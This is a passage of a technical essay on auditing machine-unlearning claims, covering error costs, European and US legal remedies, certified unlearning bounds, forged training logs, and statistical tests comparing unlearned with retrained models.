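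That randomised rule is optimal for an auditor who believes that about 35% of claims are false, so minimax implicitly assumes a pessimistic base rate. An auditor with good reason to believe that only 5% are false would refuse only at 14 or more, and would wrongly refuse many fewer honest providers. Minimax also requires the cost ratio, which is usually more disputed than the base rate. It is most useful for the first audits in a new field, when there are no past verdicts from which to estimate the base rate.

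### "Undecided" as a third verdict

Suppose the auditor can return "undecided" instead of certifying or refusing, and gather more evidence at half the cost of a false accusation. She should do so whenever certifying and refusing would each cost more than that on average. At the 10 to 1 ratio, certifying costs more than 0.5 when p is above 5%, and refusing costs more than 0.5 when p is below 50%. With a base rate of 20%, these limits correspond to likelihood ratios of 0.21 and 4. She therefore certifies at 12 right answers or fewer, returns "undecided" at 13 or 14, and refuses at 15 or more.

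False accusations drop to 2.1% while false certifications stay at 3.2%, and the average cost per 100 claims falls from 17 to 14, including the cost of delays. About 11% of true claims and 16% of false ones end up undecided. The third verdict would never lower the average cost if a delay cost more than 0.91 times as much as a false accusation. Lin and colleagues include the cost of this choice in their model of auditing, where each inspection adds the same fixed cost. Abraham Wald's sequential test applies the same idea at every step, and the auditor keeps collecting evidence as long as the likelihood ratio stays between two limits.

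*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) builds abstention into a procedure for choosing among candidate unlearned models. The procedure first excludes any candidate that appears to do better on the forgotten facts than on comparable facts it never learned. A candidate that passes is only "not demonstrably retaining" the material, which is closer to "undecided" than to "forgotten".

### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

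Manufacturers have dealt with the same two errors for about a century. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a few items from a shipment and accepts or rejects the whole shipment. The *producer's risk* is the probability that the buyer rejects a good shipment, and the *consumer's risk* is the probability that the buyer accepts a bad one. In an unlearning audit, the producer's risk corresponds to the rate of false accusation and the consumer's risk to the rate of false certification.

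Buyer and seller agree in advance on what counts as good, what counts as bad, and how large each risk may be, commonly 5% for the seller and 10% for the buyer. They then look for the smallest sample that meets both limits. With the publisher's 20 questions, no threshold meets both. With 23 questions and a threshold of 16, the risks are 4.7% for the seller and 7.2% for the buyer.

This seems a good model for a contract between a publisher and a provider, because the parties can negotiate two percentages more easily than agree on the monetary value of a leaked manuscript. But it leaves a gap between good and bad models. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly would pass the 23-question test 76% of the time, and neither party has promised anything about such a model. The gap serves as an equivalence margin, and the parties should agree on it just as explicitly.

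### What the errors cost under European law

The cost ratio depends on whose costs the auditor counts. A provider bears most of the cost of a false accusation but little of the harm to the person whose record stays in the model, so a regulator has to count both.

Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and Article 83 sets the maximum fine for violating it at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million. A fine is a poor measure of the harm from a false certification, since it reflects the company's revenue as well as the victim's loss. But when a regulator fines a provider that did erase the data, the fine is part of the cost of the false accusation.

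The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 gives the fullest picture of how a European regulator might run such an audit, although it deals with a related claim, that a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. A model with a low average risk over thousands of people would therefore still fail if the risk were high for one of them. Regulators may require different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. That fits the Bayes rule, because the harm from a false certification grows with the number of people who can attack the model.

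According to the EDPB, a regulator that cannot confirm that the measures taken were effective may conclude that the organisation has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, so an inconclusive audit can end in a refusal. The consequences include a fine, a temporary restriction, erasure of part of the training data or, where that isn't possible, erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself. Before choosing, regulators may weigh the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and whether a remedy such as retraining is technically and financially feasible.

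EU legislators are debating how much effort removal should require. The Commission has proposed that organisations which find sensitive data, such as health records, in a model must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, notably if it meant re-engineering the model, they would instead have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties, according to text quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The member states agreed a similar position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes their fallback as applying when deletion is technically impossible. The proposal isn't law yet, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

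If some version of suppression is acceptable, a provider that can't remove sensitive data could claim to have suppressed it instead, and the auditor would have to test what the model outputs rather than whether a trace of the data remains. False accusations might also cost providers less, since a provider wrongly refused a certificate of removal could sometimes add an output filter instead of retraining.

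### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than fines. In 2019, it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had collected from consumers, along with any "algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from that data. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, dates the remedy of model deletion to that year. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites earlier work by Tiffany Li on the limits of remedies that delete the data but not the models.

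The case of the photo app Everalbum is closer to unlearning. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company broke a promise to delete the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those files, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. An auditor who wrongly certified these deletions would have let Everalbum keep both the files and the models.

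A company falsely accused under this regime could lose its whole model. *Explaining model disgorgement*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, distinguishes destroying a model from "disgorgement", which removes the offending data and its effects but leaves the rest. Because disgorgement can be difficult or impossible, an order for it can amount to an order to destroy the model and start again.

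It is less clear how keen US regulators still are on the remedy. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls the January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI leadership a significant shift in federal policy. That shift might make new deletion orders rarer, though the executive order doesn't undo the earlier ones.

### One person's record and dangerous knowledge

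If a provider falsely claims to have removed one person's address, the harm can be severe, for example if a stalker is looking for them, but it falls mainly on that person and is usually limited to their household. The total harm grows when a single verdict covers the provider's whole deletion process, because a false certification then affects everyone who requested deletion.

Now suppose the forget set holds instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, and the provider wants to publish the model's weights. One false certification could put many strangers at risk, and the provider can't recall the weights. If false certification is 1,000 times as harmful as false accusation and the base rate is still 20%, the likelihood-ratio threshold falls to 0.004. With 20 questions, the auditor would have to refuse to certify any model that gets 10 or more right, and a model that knows nothing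 gets that many right 59% of the time.

Few providers would submit to an audit that refuses most of the models that have forgotten. A larger test avoids this. With 100 questions, the same threshold means refusing any model that answers 63 or more correctly. Only 0.6% of models that guess would fail, and fewer than one in 10,000 of those with 80% accuracy would pass. An extreme cost ratio is therefore a reason to demand a larger test, and a reason to refuse nearly every model only when a larger test is impossible. Detecting fainter traces would take more than 100 questions, and for hazardous material a faint trace may be enough to do harm.

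An audit for leftover traces also covers only part of the safety question. The model might generalise from the remaining data, as with the pictures of Spiderman, so the auditor would need to test what the model can do as well.

### The case for taking false accusation seriously

A false accusation can harm both the provider and its users, so its cost should not be set low just because providers are often large companies and the people asking for erasure are not. A wrongly accused provider may have to pay for a retraining it didn't need. If it unlearns again more aggressively to be safe, the model may get worse for every user, with no gain in privacy because the data had already been removed. A public finding of non-compliance also damages the provider's reputation, and a later correction may not repair it.

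Deleting a model also harms third parties. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, points out that AI systems are part of supply chains in which many parties share control and seemingly unrelated organisations depend on one another. A hospital that built a tool on a deleted model loses the tool, although it had no part in the dispute.

An audit that never certifies falsely can still do harm by refusing good results. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes software that checks whether a computed unlearning result meets its promised guarantee. In a stress test, one version, which reuses earlier evidence to save computation, released no bad results but at first certified only 4,838 of 7,293 good ones, about two thirds. A version that computed the evidence afresh certified 99.97% of the good ones, so the lower rate came from reusing evidence.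 An auditor who counted only false certifications would have seen no difference between the two versions.

Much of the disagreement about the cost ratio goes away once the consequences of the verdict are specified. If a refusal only means that the provider has to answer more questions, a false accusation does little harm, and the threshold of 13 right answers may be sensible. If it means deleting the model, a false accusation might do five times as much harm as a false certification. With 20% of claims false, the likelihood-ratio threshold then rises to 20, and the auditor needs 16 right answers. A score of 14 would justify withholding a certificate and asking for more evidence, but not ordering deletion. The EDPB's range of measures allows this, since a regulator can begin with a mild measure and reserve erasure of the model for strong evidence.

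No regulator seems to have fixed error rates for unlearning audits. The EDPB's standards are "insignificant" likelihood and "sufficient evidence", but it gives no percentage for either and leaves national authorities to assess each case. Drug regulators, by contrast, published both a margin and a confidence level. Until someone does the same for unlearning, each auditor has to set her own threshold. If she publishes the base rate and cost ratio she assumed, along with the likelihood ratio she found, a provider or complainant who disagrees with her assumptions can check whether different ones would have changed the verdict.

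## Certified unlearning as a limit on every test

The error rates of the publisher's 20 questions apply only to that test. An auditor with better questions, or with access to the model's weights, might achieve lower ones. But the proofs behind certified unlearning limit how low any test's error rates can be.

### The definition and its origin

The definition compares two models, both random, because training and unlearning use random numbers. One is the unlearned model. The other is a reference model made without the forget set, which for now can be the retrained model. An unlearning algorithm is *(ε, δ)-certified* if both of these statements hold for every set S of possible models:

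P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in S) + δ

P(reference model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in S) + δ

S might contain all the models that complete a certain sentence correctly, or all those whose first weight is positive. Epsilon (ε), which is zero or more, limits how much more likely any kind of model can be under one procedure than under the other. The limit is a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718, so a model can be at most 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1 and 148 times as likely at ε = 5. Delta (δ), between 0 and 1, allows for exceptions. It has to be tiny, because an algorithm that retrains properly 95% of the time and returns the original model the other 5% meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05.

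The two inequalities come from *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for publishing statistics about people. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) give the example of publishing an average cholesterol level with enough random noise added that any result would be about as likely if one person's record were different. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) applied the same standard to compare a model that has had a record removed with one never trained on it.

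Guo and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough for the two models' weights to be close. In their example, each record affects one weight of a linear model, and that weight is exactly zero unless the record was in the training data. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the non-zero weight knows that the record was there. Adding random noise hides the record's presence because both models then have small non-zero weights.

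If the training algorithm is already differentially private, the provider can meet the definition by leaving the model unchanged. But most differentially private models lose a good deal of accuracy, and certified unlearning can lose less. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, studied convex problems, a simple class with no false minima, with n training examples and d parameters. Their algorithm can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) examples while the model still performs well on new data, whereas differential privacy alone guarantees only about n/d^(1/2). With 10,000 parameters, that is a tenfold difference, ignoring constants.

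### From the definition to error rates

Suppose an auditor wants to tell the two kinds of model apart. Her null hypothesis is that the model is a reference model, and the alternative is that the provider trained it on all the data and then ran the certified algorithm. A *false alarm* occurs when she rejects a reference model, and a *missed detection* occurs when she accepts an unlearned one.

Whatever her test measures, it sorts all possible models into those she rejects and those she accepts. Let S be the models she rejects. Then P(reference model is in S) is the false-alarm rate and P(unlearned model is in S) is 1 minus the missed-detection rate. Putting these into the first line of the definition gives 1 − missed detection ≤ e^ε × false alarm + δ, or

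e^ε × false alarm + missed detection ≥ 1 − δ

Next let S be the models she accepts. The second line of the definition becomes 1 − false alarm ≤ e^ε × missed detection + δ, or

false alarm + e^ε × missed detection ≥ 1 − δ

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) gives this derivation for differential privacy. Wasserman and Zhou had already derived a limit on power for δ = 0 in *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008). In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) also proved the converse, that an algorithm has the (ε, δ) guarantee if both inequalities hold for every test. A certificate is therefore equivalent to a limit on all tests. The result also covers randomized tests. Lin and colleagues state the equivalence for unlearning.

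Power is 1 minus the missed-detection rate, so each inequality puts a ceiling on it, and the lower ceiling applies. At a 5% false-alarm rate, with δ close to zero:

| ε | Ceiling from e^ε × false alarm | Ceiling from 1 − (1 − false alarm) ÷ e^ε | Greatest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 42.4% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 65.1% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 87.1% | 36.9% |
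| 3 | none | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5 | none | 99.4% | 99.4% |

At ε = 0.1, the best possible test is barely better than rejecting 5% of models at random. Most of the protection disappears between ε = 2 and ε = 3, so a certificate with ε = 3 is much weaker than a reader might expect from such a small number.

The guarantee also limits how far any evidence can shift an opinion. With δ = 0, the likelihood ratio between the two histories can't exceed e^ε, so at ε = 1, someone who starts out 50% sure that the model was once trained on a record can end up at most 73% sure.

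Few algorithms would let an auditor reach these ceilings. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that only a mechanism that uses its whole privacy budget to reveal one person's information reaches them. At ε = 3, such a mechanism would leave a visible mark on 95% of the models trained on the data and on 5% of those that weren't.

Using only one of the inequalities can overstate an auditor's power. Lin and colleagues assume that she can reach the ceiling in the third column, which at ε = 1 gives a detection rate of 65% per inspection, but no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can exceed 13.6%. They also treat repeated inspections as independent, which gives a detection rate of 96% after three, though they acknowledge that tests on the same model may have correlated errors. Three inspections of the same model amount to one test with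 a false-alarm rate of at most 15%, so their combined power can't exceed 41%, however the errors are related.

### The whole trade-off curve

A single pair of ε and δ may not fully describe how much protection an algorithm gives. Dong and colleagues prefer the whole trade-off function, the curve of the lowest possible missed-detection rate at each false-alarm rate. If only ε is known and δ = 0, the curve consists of two straight lines that meet where the two error rates are equal, at 1/(1 + e^ε). This rate is 27% for ε = 1 and 4.7% for ε = 3.

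Many methods add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and their true curve is smoother and higher. Dong and colleagues describe such a guarantee with one number, μ. Telling the two models apart is then at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a bell curve of standard deviation 1 is centred on 0 or μ.

For μ = 1, the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a power of 26%. Converting the same guarantee to an (ε, δ) pair with δ = 0.00001 gives an ε of about 4.4, and an auditor who saw only that pair would compute a ceiling of 99% on power. Both figures are correct, but the pair leaves out most of the protection, so a provider with a good certificate has a reason to publish the curve.

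The curve also describes repeated runs more accurately. If the provider repeats training and unlearning with fresh random numbers, each run is new evidence. Adding up ε over three runs at ε = 1 gives a total of 3 and a ceiling of 95%, while the exact result that Kairouz and colleagues proved gives a ceiling of 47%. No single pair of ε and δ describes the combined guarantee exactly, which is Dong and colleagues' main complaint about the older definition. Querying the same released model more times doesn't raise the ceiling, because those queries aren't new runs.

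### Which reference, and so which null

Researchers use several versions of the definition, and each gives the auditor a different null hypothesis.

Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the output of the same training algorithm run on the data without the record. The null is that this retraining produced the model, so noise added only during unlearning would be evidence against the null. They therefore add noise during the original training, so that retrained models have it too. This can reduce accuracy even if nobody asks for a deletion.

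Sekhari and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a reference model that is trained without the forget set and then put through unlearning with an empty forget set. The null becomes the same pipeline with nothing to forget. Unlearning adds noise to both models, so the original training needs none. An auditor who compares the unlearned model with an ordinary retrained one tests the wrong null, and might accuse an honest provider because she detected the noise. A procedure that sets every weight to zero satisfies the definition with ε = 0 but is useless, so they separately require good performance on new data.

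*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the unlearned models be close enough to those of some reference algorithm that never sees the forget set. To reject the null that such an algorithm exists, the auditor would have to rule out every candidate, and a comparison with one kind of retrained model can't do that. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* recommended a similar null. For δ = 0, Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a test that doesn't require producing the reference. If two unlearned models with different forget sets are each within ε of the same reference, they must be within 2ε of each other, so an auditor can compare those two directly.

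All three versions have to hold for every dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues instead fix one dataset and one forget set, which they call a weaker notion. An auditor can estimate this version by training many models on those data. But a good result for a random sample of faces doesn't establish the same for a person whose photographs are unusual. Under the stronger versions, a single failing forget set refutes the provider's promise, but the auditor can't confirm it by testing more sets.

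The publisher's auditor doesn't have to choose, because her reference value of 50% is the same under every version.

### An honest provider and one that did nothing

The ceilings apply to a provider that ran the certified algorithm. If it ran the algorithm correctly, it has kept its promise even if a faint trace remains, so a missed detection isn't necessarily a false certification. A false alarm is still a false accusation, and a low ceiling protects such a provider from being accused.

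A provider that did nothing gets no such protection. Suppose the auditor wants to accuse at most 5% of the providers that really ran the certified algorithm. A model that only guesses gets at least 15 of the 20 questions right 2.1% of the time, and an honestly unlearned model can do so at most e^ε times as often, plus δ. She has to raise her threshold as ε grows:

| Certified ε | Right answers needed to accuse | Honest providers accused, at most | Providers caught if the model is still right 80% of the time |
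|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.1% | 80% |
| 1 | 16 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 2 | 16 | 4.4% | 63% |
| 3 | 17 | 2.6% | 41% |

A loose certificate also protects a provider that never ran the algorithm, because the auditor must allow for the traces that an honest algorithm may leave. The auditor can recover the lost power by asking more questions, but only as far as this allowance permits, since at ε = 3 an honest model might show a trace quite often.

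A certificate also covers an algorithm's whole distribution of outputs, but the auditor usually sees only one released model. With Gaussian noise, any set of weights could in principle have come from either training history. A valid proof about an algorithm is therefore not evidence that the provider ran it.

### Can the weights show that a model has forgotten?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can get that evidence from the weights, or even from a full record of the training. Each training step moves the weights by an average over a small batch of examples, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose a provider has kept a log of every batch and of the weights after every step. It can fake the removal of a record as follows:

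1. Find each step whose batch contained the record.
2. Search the remaining data for a batch that would have moved the weights almost identically.
3. Write the substitute batch into the log.

Thudi and colleagues call this *forging* and show that it works on standard models and datasets. An inspector who recomputes each step has to tolerate small differences because computers round numbers differently. The forged log passes if the substitutes stay within that tolerance. It omits the record and ends at exactly the weights the provider started with.

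The same weights can therefore come from training with the record or without it. If "unlearned" means that the weights could have come from training on the retain set, a provider can unlearn by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a provider can make is that it ran a particular algorithm, and that an outsider must be able to check this. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a provider supplies a proof that a program ran as stated. In their view, certified methods need the same check, to show that the provider ran the certified algorithm.

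The argument is strong against any definition based on one set of weights. Thudi and colleagues extend it to definitions based on distributions, arguing that a provider could sample the substitute batches so that the weights have the same distribution as before. That seems to go too far, because the provider has to know how training on the record would have gone to choose those sampling probabilities, while the reference algorithm in certified unlearning has no access to the record. Doing nothing still fails the certified definition unless the original training was already differentially private, or close to it.

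Forging doesn't make statistical evidence worthless either. If the publisher's auditor gets 19 right answers out of 20, the provider might forge a log to show that these weights are possible without the manuscript. But a model that never saw the manuscript would do that well in only about 2 of every 100,000 audits, which is rare enough to reject the null. So the weights can give strong evidence that a model has kept something, even if they can't prove that it has forgotten.

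*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on retraining are generally not auditable, but responds by replacing the unknown retrained model with a criterion of statistical independence that an auditor can check on outputs. Together with a requirement that the model stay useful, this criterion implies the retraining-based guarantee.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether forgetting concerns how a model was trained or what other people can learn from it. Thudi and colleagues ask what a provider should do if two people contributed identical records and only one wants theirs removed. Retraining without one copy may change the model very little, so someone worried only about exposure gains little from it. A person who has withdrawn consent, or an author who wants a work out of the training data, may still insist on it. Output tests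 can address concerns about exposure, but confirming that the data was removed from training requires a check on what the provider did.

### Certificates for neural networks

According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, most certified algorithms require a convex training error or a unique best model. A convex error is shaped like a bowl, so a proof can bound how far the lowest point moves when one record is removed. Guo and colleagues use the bowl's curvature to take a single step from the old lowest point towards the new one, and hide the remaining error with noise. The step is exact for least-squares regression, and ε is 0. For logistic regression, it leaves an error whose worst-case size grows in proportion to the number of removals.

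A neural network's error surface has no such bowl. A provider could run the same code on a network and get a value of ε, but no proof would support it. Most earlier methods for non-convex problems require a *smoothness constant*, a limit on how sharply the slope of the error can change, which can rarely be computed for modern networks. One of these methods, rewind-to-delete, needs noise that grows exponentially with this constant.

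Koloskova and colleagues removed the smoothness requirement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, describes noisy fine-tuning of this kind as the usual route for non-convex models, alongside methods that approximate the curvature. The main version works like this:

1. Shrink the original model's weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most C₀.
2. Compute a training step on the retain set only, and limit the length of its gradient to C₁.
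3. Take the step and add Gaussian noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T steps in all, then fine-tune on the retain set without noise.

To see why this works, imagine a second model that never saw the forget set and goes through the same steps. After step 1 the two models are at most 2C₀ apart, and the limit on the gradient controls how much further they can separate, so enough noise will blur the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning can't bring the lost information back, because it doesn't use the forget set. With learning rate γ, the proof requires noise of variance

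σ² = 9 × ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² ÷ (ε²T)

Halving ε therefore quadruples the variance. The number of steps has a best value, C₀/(γC₁), beyond which each step needs more noise again.

Koloskova and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 throughout, which caps the power of a 5% test at 13.6%. They removed a random tenth of the training data from two small image classifiers, one with about 4,000 parameters and one with about 20,000. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps. In the run they plot for the larger network, it cut accuracy to almost zero, but the model recovered quickly because some useful information had survived. That network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining. The advantage was smaller at 50% accuracy, which took 23 passes compared with 30 for retraining.

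These are tiny networks with modest accuracy. For a harder test, the researchers froze a larger image network trained on public data and applied unlearning only to a small three-layer network on top. With 100 classes of images, the method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, and retraining took 34. Differentially private training never got above 20% within 50 passes, even with ε = 50, where the ceiling on power is practically 100%.

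Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited two certified methods and have so far found nothing that contradicts their guarantees. Model size is the bigger obstacle. Koloskova and colleagues' method adds noise of the same variance to every weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. The limit on the length of the model's weight vector stays at C₀ unless the provider raises it, which requires more noise. A language model with 8 billion parameters has 400,000 times as many as the larger of the two small networks, so with the same settings the noise would be about 630 times as long. Koloskova and colleagues list this as a limitation.

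Freezing most of a large model and unlearning only the top layers avoids much of the noise. The certificate then covers the whole model only if the frozen part was never trained on the forget set, and a provider can rarely promise that if it trained the frozen part on text from the open web.

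## What the unlearned model is compared with

Without a certificate, an auditor has to judge forgetting by comparison, and her choice of reference determines her null hypothesis. If she uses retrained models, "forgotten" means the unlearned model behaves as they do. If she uses facts the model never learned, it means the model does no better on the forgotten facts than on those it never learned. She can also compare how fast the unlearned model relearns the knowledge with how fast a model without it would learn it. A model can pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

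### Two honest retrainings can fail to match

Retrained models are the obvious reference, but retraining with different settings gives a different distribution of models. Mónica Ribero, Antonin Schrab and Arthur Gretton measured how much this matters in *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests*. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and picked ten images at random as the forget set. For each training or unlearning procedure, they produced 5,000 models and divided them into ten groups of 500 to repeat every test ten times.

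Their reference was retraining on the retain set with the original settings. Two of the procedures they compared with it were also honest retrainings, one with five passes through the data instead of ten, and one with batches of 256 images instead of 128. The other four were simplified versions of approximate methods:

- fine-tuning on the retain set;
- pruning the neurons most active on the forgotten images;
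- selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the parameters that matter most for the forgotten images;
- training on the forgotten images with random labels, then fine-tuning on the retain set.

One of the statistics in their two-sample tests was the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

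Similarity is close to 1 for two models with nearly the same outputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The true MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same. To set the threshold, the researchers shuffled the models between the groups many times and rejected the null if the MMD for the original groups exceeded about 95% of the shuffled values. They also used the *hockey-stick divergence*, the smallest δ that satisfies one inequality in the certified-unlearning definition at a given ε. This let them test for a match within ε = 0.1 instead of an exact match.

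| Procedure | Rejections in 10 runs: MMD, exact match | Rejections in 10 runs: hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Rejections in 10 runs: three-sample test (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pruning | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| SSD | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Random labels | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining, half as long | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Retraining, larger batches | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The MMD test rejected both honest retrainings every time. One of the other statistics never rejected the retraining with larger batches, but it also missed nearly all the approximate methods. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the test still rejected the shorter retraining in all ten runs but rejected pruning in only one, so an honest provider would have done worse than one that had only pruned some neurons. This is probably because ten images out of about 45,000 hardly affect the model, so a method that changes little stays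 close to both the original and the retrained models, while halving the training changes the outputs much more.

A later summary, *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), calls such rejections false positives. Strictly speaking, they are correct, because the distributions do differ. The error occurs when an auditor takes a difference from this retraining to mean that the model still contains the forgotten data.

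### A null that covers every honest retraining

The paper's remedy is a *composite* null, which states that the model matches some way of retraining without the forget set. There is still no practical test for it. Unless the allowed retraining methods are limited, this null covers every batch size, training length and learning rate, and even forged training runs like those of Thudi and colleagues.

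A restricted version looks feasible. The auditor and the provider could agree on a list of, say, five acceptable retraining procedures before the audit. She would compare the unlearned model with each and reject the whole null only if all five tests reject at the 5% level. This needs no correction for multiple tests. If the unlearned model matches one procedure on the list, the test against that procedure wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, and she can't reject the whole null unless that test rejects. But she would need five sets of retrained models, and an unlearning method that left a trace would pass if its model resembled those from any one of the procedures.

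### Nearer to the retrained model or to the original?

Ribero and her coauthors instead compare three groups: original, unlearned and retrained models. They took the test from Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, who built it to decide which of two image generators produces samples closer to real images. For unlearning, the null is that the unlearned models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the originals. The statistic is

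z = [MMD²(unlearned, retrained) − MMD²(unlearned, original)] ÷ standard error

and the auditor rejects the null when z exceeds 1.645. Both distances use the same sample of unlearned models, so their errors are correlated. Bounliphone and colleagues worked out that correlation, which gives the test more power than splitting the sample in two.

As the table shows, the three-sample test passed both honest retrainings and training with random labels, but rejected fine-tuning, pruning and SSD every time. Ribero warns against ranking the methods by these results because the implementations were simplified.

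The test solves the problem with batch sizes, but it sets a low standard. When Bounliphone and colleagues moved a target distribution step by step from one candidate towards the other, the p-values flipped between 0 and 1 around the midpoint. In the publisher's audit, where the original model gets 80% of the questions right and a retrained one 50%, the midpoint is 65%. A model that still gets 64% right would pass the test however many questions the auditor asked. A model that gets only 10% right would also pass, because it is 40 points from the retrained model and 70 from the original, even though a score that low is also a trace.

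"Unlearning was effective" is also still the null, so weak evidence again favours the provider. The auditor can easily fix this by issuing a certificate only when z is below −1.645, which is evidence that the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models than to the original ones. She can return "undecided" for values between that and the threshold for rejection. Being closer to the retrained models only means being more than halfway there, so for a stricter test she could require the distance from the retrained models to be at most, say, a tenth of the distance between the retrained and original models. This is an equivalence margin expressed as a fraction of the effect the deletion should have.

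Such a margin is useful only if the deletion has a measurable effect. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out one record at a time, and tried to detect each deletion with membership inference. Many deletions went undetected in the models' outputs, although retraining had certainly removed the records. In one analysis, 7.8% of the deletions were detectable only from internal features that the model's final layer discards.

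Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how many deletions one set of features can tell apart. Suppose each of n records has its own linear score, which has to respond to that record's deletion and respond at most a fraction ρ as strongly to any other. The number of features must then be at least

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ²)

For 1,000 records and ρ = 0.1, that is 91 features, far more than the ten outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier for one image. Requests to delete several records are even harder to verify, because a score that responds to the deletion of one record can make a partial deletion look complete. So before testing any provider, the auditor should check that her measurement separates original models from retrained ones, because otherwise a provider that did nothing will pass.

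### When unlearning can't reach the retrained model

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He, Goyal and Arora) proves that the order of the training data can keep an unlearned model away from the retrained one when the unlearning method is *local*, meaning that it uses only gradients on the forget set and has no information about the training order. The theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. The provider trains in two stages on two datasets, and each stage penalises moving the weights far from where the previous stage ended. The provider then unlearns by gradient ascent on the squared error.

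Take two models trained in opposite orders and apply the same unlearning steps to both. When we subtract one model's weights from the other's, the correct answers in the forget set cancel out, which leaves

gap after t steps = (I + M)^t × gap at the start, with M = (2η/k) × XᵀX

Here X holds the k forgotten examples, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the gap by a number greater than 1 in the directions along which the forgotten examples vary. If that number is 1.1, the gap is 117 times as wide after 50 steps, which is too wide for one retrained reference to fit both models.

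An auditor might try to avoid this by giving each provider its own reference, retrained in the order that provider used. This helps only for a limited number of gradient ascent steps, because the gap between two such references stays fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. But running gradient ascent past that point tends to ruin the model, so the theorem is strongest in cases that sensible providers would avoid.

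The researchers therefore also did short runs on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, with the forget set (refusals of unsafe requests) first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the forget set. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. For some models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. These experiments show that the result of unlearning depends on the training order, but the researchers didn't measure how far each model was from a retrained one.

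The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, training designed to make deletion easier, or certified methods. Ribero's description of it, that a model can never perfectly forget by adjusting its current settings, is too broad. Koloskova and colleagues' certified method also starts from the current weights, yet it has a proved bound. The theorem isn't an argument against the retrained reference either. If a provider's method doesn't match that reference because of the training order, the person who asked for deletion is still left with a model that differs from one trained without the data.

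### Facts the model never learned

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Sen Yang and Yuen-Hei Yeung use a reference that doesn't require retraining. They taught language models invented facts, made them unlearn some, and compared the forgotten facts with similar invented facts that no model had seen. They used nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with five random seeds each, giving 45 combinations, or *cells*. In each cell, the model learned four facts to forget and four to keep. To check their criteria, they also trained a matched reference on the same stream of text without the four facts to forget.

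Their screen works as follows:

1. Compute how improbable the unlearned model finds each forgotten fact, in wordings that neither training nor unlearning used.
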